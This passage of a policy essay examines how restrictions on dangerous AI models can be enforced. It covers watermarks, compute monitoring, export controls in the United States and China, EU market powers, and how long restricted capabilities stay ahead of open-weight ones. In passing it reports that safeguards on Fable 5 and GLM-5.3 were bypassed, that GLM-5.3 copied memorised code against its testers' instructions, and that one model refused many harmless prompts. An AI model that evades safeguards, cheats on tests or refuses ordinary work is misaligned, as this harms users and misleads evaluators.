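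Claude Sonnet 4.6's strictness also affected harmless prompts. It answered only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%. The ones it failed to answer were mainly close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, such as general questions about virology or biosafety, so students and scientists in those fields would be most affected.

Getting answers takes very little persistence. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave a substantive response to 379 of the 398 risky prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability. It concludes that even the best safeguards on hosted models offer little practical security while capable and permissive open-weight models are free to download.

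That conclusion is convincing for anything an open-weight model already does well. It is weaker for the hardest tasks, because BioTIER records whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct. A permissive model that knows little virology would score as badly as one with expert knowledge. Marshall and colleagues also asked their questions without jailbreaks, so the high scores don't show how well the best models would resist a determined attacker.

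### Fingerprints and watermarks in weights

A developer that can't see how people use a copy may still want to recognise it. A fingerprint is a feature that already sets a model apart, such as a statistical pattern in its weights or an unusual set of mistakes. A watermark is a feature the developer adds on purpose. For example, it can train the model to give a meaningless reply to a secret phrase, or shift many weights by tiny amounts according to a secret pattern. The developer can test the secret phrase even if it has only hosted access to the suspected copy, but it needs the weights file to check for the secret pattern.

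Fingerprints have exposed at least one copied model. In 2024 a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that interprets images. Developers in Beijing noticed that it closely matched their own MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Llama3-V could read ancient characters from bamboo strips, a skill the developers had taught their model with unpublished data, and it made the same errors as their model. The students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

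A developer that must share its weights can also mark each recipient's copy differently. If one of 40 holders leaks the file, the mark shows whose copy it was, which gives all 40 a reason to be careful. But two holders who compare their copies can find the weights that differ and scramble them. Compression and further training may also blur a mark, and a model distilled from a marked copy has entirely new weights, so it does not carry the mark.

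Most importantly, somebody has to find a copy before anyone can check it. The students had published theirs, but a criminal group or government that steals weights can use them for years on its own machines, where even the best watermark would go undetected.

### Monitoring of large computing clusters

Chips are easier to find than files, so a government could monitor the places where people train and run models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a plan in which states would forbid training runs above a certain amount of computing, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Inspectors from other countries would check that each state complied.

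This works much better for training than for use. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors who monitor every large cluster in the world could still miss a leaked copy in an office basement. Barnett would allow people to keep using existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. If a dangerous model were created, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

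The simpler parts of such a system need no new technology. In their earlier paper, Barnett and colleagues gave their highest readiness rating to tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. They gave their lowest rating to chips that report their own location, software that monitors what chips are doing, and monitoring of consumer computers. Inspectors could count the chips in a building today, but they couldn't yet be confident about what the chips were running, especially if a state was trying to deceive them.

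Better training methods also undermine a limit on cluster size. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a model that once took 10,000 chips would take about 1,100 at the slowest rate and about three at the fastest. Governments would therefore have anywhere from almost no time to some years to act.

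States may not agree to any of this. Military data centres are an obstacle, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. A government that only wants to make a leaked model less convenient to use could take much weaker measures, such as requiring cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of chips.

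### Proving that every copy is gone

If a developer deletes a model it considers too dangerous, other governments, or the developer's own, will want proof. Barnett calls verifiably deleting weights an unsolved problem, even when the developer is telling the truth.

Monitoring copies is difficult partly because training itself produces many of them. The developer runs many instances of the model on different chips and saves checkpoints. Inspectors would have to account for each of these and for any copy someone made before they arrived.

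Logs that nobody can alter would help, but they would not be enough, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct weights from physical traces, such as a chip's power use, without leaving a log entry. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider because it owns the building and the machines. A government that suspects a rival of keeping a secret copy is worried about this kind of copying by the developer itself.

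Computer scientists can show that a particular device no longer holds a file. An inspector fills the device's entire memory with random data and then asks the device to return it. If the device returns all of it correctly, it had no room left for anything else. The test covers only devices the inspector knows about, so it can't detect a copy on a hidden drive.

Deletion is even harder to prove once other parties have received the weights. Barnett thinks the authorities may be able to stop the weights from spreading further if only a small group has them, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. If a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett therefore wants governments to monitor what its chips are running from then on, even if it says it has deleted the weights.

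## Enforcement by contract, export control and law

Someone who detects a breach still needs a way to stop it or punish it. Enforcing a restriction on a model or dataset takes four things:

- An identifiable holder or user: the enforcer has to know who has the copy or the account.
- A detectable breach: somebody has to notice that the holder broke the rule.
- Jurisdiction: the enforcer needs power over that person or company.
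- A penalty that bites: breaking the rule has to cost more than it is worth.

The penalty needed to deter a violation depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company would gain $1 million by breaking a rule and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $10 million to deter it. Someone who wants to start a pandemic may not care about any penalty, so enforcement has to prevent them from getting access.

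| Instrument | Whom the enforcer can identify | How a breach comes to light | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account closure | the account's owner, if vetting worked | the provider's logs | the provider's customers, in any country | loss of access |
| Licence terms | people who accepted the licence | often only if they publish their work | parties within reach of a court | damages or a court order |
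| Takedown request | the site that hosts the file | a public search | sites that obey the relevant law | liability for the site if it refuses |
| Funders' conditions | grant holders | reports, audits and publications | funded institutions | loss of funding |
| Export control | companies that send technology abroad | company records and investigations | mainly the country's own companies and residents | fines and prison |
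| Criminal law | suspects | an investigation, usually after the harm | people the state can arrest | prison |

### Accounts, licences and takedown requests

A provider can close an account without going to court. Losing access hurts a security firm that has built its work around a restricted model much more than it hurts a criminal who bought stolen access and can buy more. Closing an account has no effect on anyone who holds a copy of the model.

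A developer that publishes weights can forbid certain uses in the licence. Meta's terms for Llama ban military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not cut off the researchers' access by closing an account, and it had little prospect of winning a lawsuit in China. The breach came to light because the researchers had described their work in a paper.

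A licence also binds only people who accept it, so it doesn't bind someone who gets leaked weights from a third party. Copyright would bind that person, but it may not cover weights, because American copyright protects human authorship and a training program sets the weights automatically. Trade secret law can help against a thief, but it offers much less protection once the secret is generally known.

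Takedown requests also rely on copyright. Under American law, a site that promptly removes a file when asked avoids liability for hosting it. If the person who posted the file objects, the site restores it after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues. Meta sent takedown requests over LLaMA in March 2023, and GitHub removed a program that helped people download the weights. But takedowns mostly make a file less convenient to find, as with pirated music. The LLaMA weights were circulating through BitTorrent, in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so no single site could remove them.

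### Funding conditions and criminal law

Funders have a stronger position, because a university is easy to identify and depends on their money. A May 2025 executive order on dangerous biological research directed American agencies to add terms to their life-science grants under which a violator can lose federal funding for up to five years. The agencies can also hold the institution responsible for a researcher's violation, which gives it a reason to supervise its staff. A similar condition could work well for hazardous data, but it would not bind private companies, foreign laboratories without American grants, or a former student who kept a copy.

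Criminal law applies to everyone within a country's jurisdiction, but it mostly punishes what people do with a model. In June 2026 President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise enforcing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers, but possessing an open-weight model breaks none of these laws.

Prosecutors can also pursue people who steal AI technology. In March 2024 they charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. He allegedly copied hundreds of files over about a year. Prosecutors knew who he was and he lived in California, whereas a hacker in a country that refuses to extradite suspects would have little to fear from the same charge.

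### The American directive of June 2026

Deliberately violating the main American export control law can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. In June 2026 the US government used that law for the first time to control access to an AI model.

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for vetting models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models' cyber abilities were advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Trump expressly ruled out using the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing.

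Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released only days before. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to let any foreign person use it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, but not lawful permanent residents.

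The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security noted that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires.

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone by midnight, according to the think tank R Street.

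The government gave its reasons mostly through the press. Officials said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold identified the partner as Amazon in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, so export control was a reluctant last resort. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

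Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that other public models could do what the government was worried about, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all frontier model releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

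On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the restrictions on Mythos 5. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use the model. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with looser safeguards returned first. This order has some logic, since Mythos went only to organisations the government knew, while Fable was for the public and depended on the disputed safeguards.

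OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, at first only for about 20 customers the administration had approved. It limited the launch at the government's request and said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. OpenAI had received no directive, but the government had just shut down a competitor's product, which must have made the request hard to refuse.

The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company for two weeks to analyse and approve the model.

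The directive worked quickly because the models met every condition for enforcement. One American company ran them, anyone could see whether they were available, and the company could not risk the penalties. Anthropic's servers were a physical chokepoint, which R Street argues export controls need in order to function. R Street calls the directive a bad idea partly for that reason, but the argument is much stronger for open-weight models, which have no central server to switch off.

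### Criticism from security experts and Congress

Many security experts thought the directive had no good basis. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found that other public models, including Chinese ones, posed the same risks (Matt O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Stamos thought that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action, and that it would hurt the United States in competing with China. He has an interest in the outcome because his company sells AI security products, but his factual claim matches Anthropic's.

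If the experts are right, attackers could get the same help elsewhere and the shutdown mainly hurt defenders. The government could reply that it did not have to wait for proof of harm before acting on a credible company's warning. That argument would justify a short pause better than an 18-day ban on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected to the process: "No law. No process. No oversight." Officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest models. The Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that the defence secretary had celebrated the directive. The government reportedly did not at first plan to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. These facts don't prove that officials acted to punish Anthropic, but the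 suspicion is hard to dispel because officials used a private letter and published no criteria.

Rozenshtein also pointed out a practical problem with banning foreign employees, who may include some of the researchers best able to repair a model's safeguards.

### Whether hosted access is an export

The legal basis for the directive was uncertain. Commerce relied on two provisions. One lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China or Russia. The other lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the first provision an odd basis for an order that covered foreigners from every country, and Commerce did not explain which military intelligence uses it had in mind.

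A more general problem is that using a hosted model may not count as an export. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Giving a foreign employee the weights probably qualifies, but an ordinary user sends prompts and receives answers without ever seeing the weights. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

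Commerce could argue that access to a model leads to distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but Commerce does not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious copying is not enough to make sharing a program a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should be enough for a model.

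The comparison is legally sound but weaker as policy. Distillation can be cheap and can reproduce a dangerous ability, so a government has more reason to worry about it than about decompiling an office program, and Congress has a reason to change the law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access. The bill's supporters evidently doubted that the department already had that power.

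Rozenshtein suggested a narrower theory, under which a working attack that a model writes for a foreign user might be an export even if access to the model is not. The theory rests on export rules that define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. It would support a rule against dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if the model's safeguards could not block those answers. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the safeguards could.

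Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The Biden administration had tried a different approach. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put some model weights on the list of controlled technologies. It applied to weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations. Exporters would need a licence for every destination, and outside a group of favoured countries Commerce would normally refuse. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes three exemptions:

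- weights that the developer has published;
- closed models trained with less computing than the largest model with published weights;
- closed models built from a published one, if the extra training is at most 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever is higher.

The exemptions exist because controlling a model achieves little if anyone can download a stronger one. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, Commerce would stop controlling a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. The threshold would rise with each larger open release, without officials having to revise it. But training computation is only a rough measure of ability, so a small, efficient model with dangerous skills could fall below the threshold.

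Commerce said it did not believe any model met the threshold at the time. In May 2025, under Trump, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule applied to model weights and would not have restricted ordinary foreign users of a hosted model. The 2026 directive therefore went further than the rule that the same administration had rejected as a burden on innovation.

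The formal withdrawal came in mid-November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), companies need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it gives a company from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million in "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which equals roughly 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 each.

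Such a limit can hinder training, but it hardly affects running a leaked model. The 2-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example needs about 15 H200s, so a company could rent enough to run 50 copies before reaching the limit.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises the same legal doubt as in June, because Commerce had previously advised that providing computing power was a service its export rules did not cover. The United States appears to have issued no rule restricting the publication of open weights since October 2026.

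### China's draft catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would fall under the ban and 17 would need licences. The commerce ministry cited the danger that criminals or other groups could use such technology to attack infrastructure, defence systems and government networks.

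A large model could need a licence on any of three grounds, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it meets a definition of world-leading.

News reports describe the last ground as ranking in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking tests as applying only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. If the law firm is right that such data is a separate ground for requiring a licence, the draft covers many more models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, according to Chan's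 *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

Both tests are easy to apply but measure danger poorly. A developer could avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, or by distilling a large model into a small one that keeps much of its hacking skill. A model can also drop out of the top ten because competitors improve, even though it is still just as useful to an attacker. The draft partly makes up for these weaknesses by also listing dangerous uses. It would ban exports of technology for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for generating malicious code, but only restrict tools that find software flaws, because defenders need those too.

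The ministries would control the transfer of a model but not the use of one that stays with its provider. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through programming interfaces, websites and apps. Installing a covered model on machines abroad would count as an export, but it could qualify for an automatic licence if the machines belong to the Chinese provider.

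Technology already made public would be exempt, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). With this exemption, Beijing concedes that it cannot recall models Chinese companies have already published. The commerce ministry also promised automatic licences for new open-source work, so developers could export it once they had registered (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). If the final rules include these licences, they may restrict open weights less than the list of thresholds suggests. The ministry would still learn about releases in advance and could tighten the conditions later.

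| | American rule, January 2025 | American directive, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | trained with at least 10^26 operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | very large or world-leading models, and some others by data or use |
| Sending weights abroad | licence | licence | licence, or a ban in some cases |
| Hosted access for foreigners | not covered | licence | not covered |
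| Weights already public | exempt | neither model had any | exempt |
| State in late November 2026 | withdrawn | lifted | draft |

The public consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft, so the proposed bans and licences were not yet in force. Since 16 October, however, companies must register before they sell a listed technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad (including by supplying weights) or let a foreign party take control of its owner. This also applies to deals already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for such interim registration and suggests that Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license.

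### How Chinese developers responded

Several Chinese developers became more cautious before the rules were final. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg on 17 November. Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August.

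It isn't clear how much of this was due to the draft. Z.ai acted two months before the ministries published it. Alibaba may also have wanted to sell hosted access to its best model instead of giving it away. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a safety reason, saying models would soon be able to do real harm in cybersecurity and then in biology. Attackers already use Chinese models. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

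Alibaba withholds its model's weights, so it can monitor and block users of the hosted version. Tencent reduces its model's abilities, which still works after the model has spread, provided that nobody can easily restore what is missing. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called removing offensive material from training a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but not a complete solution.

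### The European Commission's power over market access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability on the European market or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

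This works on any company that wants European customers, wherever it is based, but less well on a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe. Gomes identifies another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards can take far too little computing to count as significant.

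Excluding a model from a market protects customers there better than it protects potential victims of attacks. A hacker outside Europe could still use the model to attack a European hospital, while the hospital's security staff could not use it to prepare for such attacks. The Commission therefore has more reason to demand better safeguards than to exclude a model that remains available elsewhere.

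### Whether restriction drives users out of sight

Gomes, an adviser to a Brazilian regional government, argues in "The Open-Weight Paradox" that restrictions may reduce what authorities can see without proportionately reducing risk.

1. Most countries and organisations cannot train frontier models, so they depend on models that others provide.
2. If a government restricts those models without offering a supervised alternative, people will still want them.
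3. Users will move to unauthorised tools, providers in other countries and smuggled chips.
4. Authorities can observe less there, so they lose oversight while much of the risk remains.

Gomes's evidence is mostly indirect. The chip-smuggling case shows that some buyers evade chip controls, but not what share do so or how many give up. He also cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that their employees used prohibited public AI tools. That figure doesn't separate suspicion from evidence. Many of the employees presumably used hosted services, whose providers could still see that use even if the employer could not.

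Events in 2026 provide a more direct test. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 after American models refused to help, which is the kind of displacement Gomes describes, though the users were defenders. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, while Fable 5 was offline. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, by mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. But Chinese models are cheaper and had been gaining users before the directive, so the figure does not show how many users left because of the shutdown. OpenRouter's traffic also runs through hosted services, so a host could still monitor it.

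Access restrictions can push governments, as well as individuals, to use other models. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could switch off its models overnight, it would damage the economies that rely on them and the American companies that sell them. A foreign ministry or bank that takes this warning seriously has a reason to run a model on its own machines, even if the American one is better.

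Whether displacement makes a restriction harmful depends partly on how good the substitute is. Suppose 100 people would misuse a hosted model and the provider would catch half of them in time, leaving 50. If the provider excludes all 100, 20 give up and 80 switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. If that model is equally good, the restriction increases the harm, because 80 attackers go unstopped instead of 50. If it gives them only half the chance of success, the restriction reduces the harm, because those 80 do as much damage as 40 would have done with the hosted model.

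In general, let d be the share of attackers the provider would catch, g the share who give up when excluded, and c their chance of success with the substitute relative to the original. The restriction reduces harm if

(1 − g) × c < 1 − d

In the example, that requires c to be below 0.625. The displacement argument is therefore strongest when the provider monitors well, attackers are persistent and the open-weight substitute is nearly as good. If no open-weight model has the capability, c is close to zero and displacement matters little.

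The argument also fits hosted models better than the open-weight models Gomes wants to defend. Excluding people from a hosted service can push them out of the provider's sight, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home is already out of sight, as Gomes acknowledges. If a developer hosts its next model instead of publishing the weights, the people who still use it become easier to monitor.

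Gomes proposes that governments address open weights through safeguards built into chips. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and check in regularly with an authority. Much of that technology is not ready, and older chips would lack it for years. He also expects subsidised access to monitored cloud services to keep more users under oversight, although people who want to avoid it would still leave. Governments could offer such services now, and they would replace some of the access that legitimate users in countries with few chips lose under a restriction.

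## How long restrictions last and what the delay is worth

A restriction on a model can stop being effective without a leak or a vetting mistake, because another developer may build an equally capable model and publish its weights. A capability's lead time is the time between the first restricted model that has it and the first freely available one. In the best-documented case, Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, the lead time was less than five months.

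### Why capabilities spread without a leak

Other developers catch up partly because training becomes cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the basic analysis, which they adapted from earlier work on data. A developer invests i dollars in computing, which buys a budget of b operations, and training turns those operations into a model with performance p:

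b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h stands for the price of hardware and f_a for the quality of the training methods. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). Developers also get more performance each year for the same investment (the performance effect), which helps the richest developers too.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, better methods halved the number of operations needed for a fixed level of accuracy about every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $28 million in a year, $8 million in two years and $2 million in three. Language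 models may not follow the same rates, but one early example fits them fairly well. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Because of the performance effect, Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to keep discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. The investors' lead matters less where performance has a ceiling, which may be the case for some attacks. Once a model can reliably break into a poorly defended hospital's network, a criminal who only wants to do that gains little from a better model.

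Falling costs alone would produce fairly long lead times. If costs fall by a factor of 3.6 a year, a developer with a quarter of the leader's budget would need about 13 months to catch up. To catch up in four months, it would need about 65% of the leader's budget. Smaller developers that catch up faster must have other advantages, such as learning from published research, distilling a stronger model, or concentrating on one skill. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, attributes the Chinese developer Z.ai's progress more simply to its being very good at its work and having built this line of models for longer than almost anyone.

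### How far open-weight models lag behind

To estimate the lag, researchers usually test an open-weight model, look for the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the most detailed estimate of the lag in hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

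AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also estimates how far Chinese models lag by comparing them with earlier American ones. It found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but closer overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI measured general ability with an index combining many benchmarks, and estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average.

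| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability, average over several models | about 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | hacking, simulated networks | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | general ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 months |

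The estimates agree reasonably well, but they all count from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had it for some time before that. They also depend heavily on which open-weight model is the latest. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed Moonshot's new model significantly below the most recent frontier models. Within a few weeks, Kimi K3 was no longer a good measure of open-weight hacking ability.

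A lag in ability also differs from a lead time, because a developer that catches up may decide not to publish its weights. If China's draft export controls or Chinese developers' own caution keep their strongest weights private, lead times will grow even if the gap in ability does not. But if a developer that publishes its weights is the first to reach some dangerous capability, there will be hardly any lead time.

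### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai warned that the model was unusually good at this and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners could use it in the meantime. Two weeks after the announcement was 28 August, 143 days after Mythos Preview launched.

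GLM-5.3 is also fairly small, with 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. At one byte per parameter, its weights fit on three H200 accelerators, which would cost about $90,000 at the price assumed earlier. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need 15 accelerators.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. The first test was ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

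In the second, internal test, models tried to take control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%, and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on none (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). These successes are too few to show which of the two best models is better, but they suggest that both can do something their predecessors could not.

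Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that let a malicious web page read any file on a visitor's computer. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells closed models that compete with cheap open-weight ones, and it was considering a stock market listing when it published the findings, as Tom's Hardware noted. The results also make its decision to restrict Mythos Preview look farsighted. Outsiders can at least download GLM-5.3 and repeat that half of the comparison.

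CAISI, one of two other organisations that have tested the model, called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That fits Anthropic's result, since Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

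Irregular, an AI security research company, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. So by the time attackers could download something like Mythos Preview, some vetted defenders could use a considerably stronger model.

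Irregular also caught GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after the testers had told it not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this happened in separate evaluations, so it doesn't invalidate the three successful attacks. But a model that remembers published code can do better on a test built from well-known software than it would on unfamiliar software. This is a reason to be careful with benchmark scores, including GLM-5.3's 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws.

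### The argument for delay

If a restriction on a capability lasts only a few months, its supporters have to show that a few months are worth having. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Until a comparable model is freely available, attackers lack the capability.
2. Defenders have the capability and use the time to make attacks less likely to succeed.
3. The harm this prevents is greater than the cost of keeping the model from everyone else.
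4. Therefore a developer should restrict the model, even though others will eventually match it.

Attackers still had some means of finding and exploiting bugs between April and August. A few people reportedly used Mythos Preview without permission from its first day. Human researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and the security company Aisle claimed that its own system beat Mythos in several tests. From June, attackers could also download GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model worried security researchers because it made capable hacking much cheaper. In AISI's tests, an attempt at the simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Opus model.

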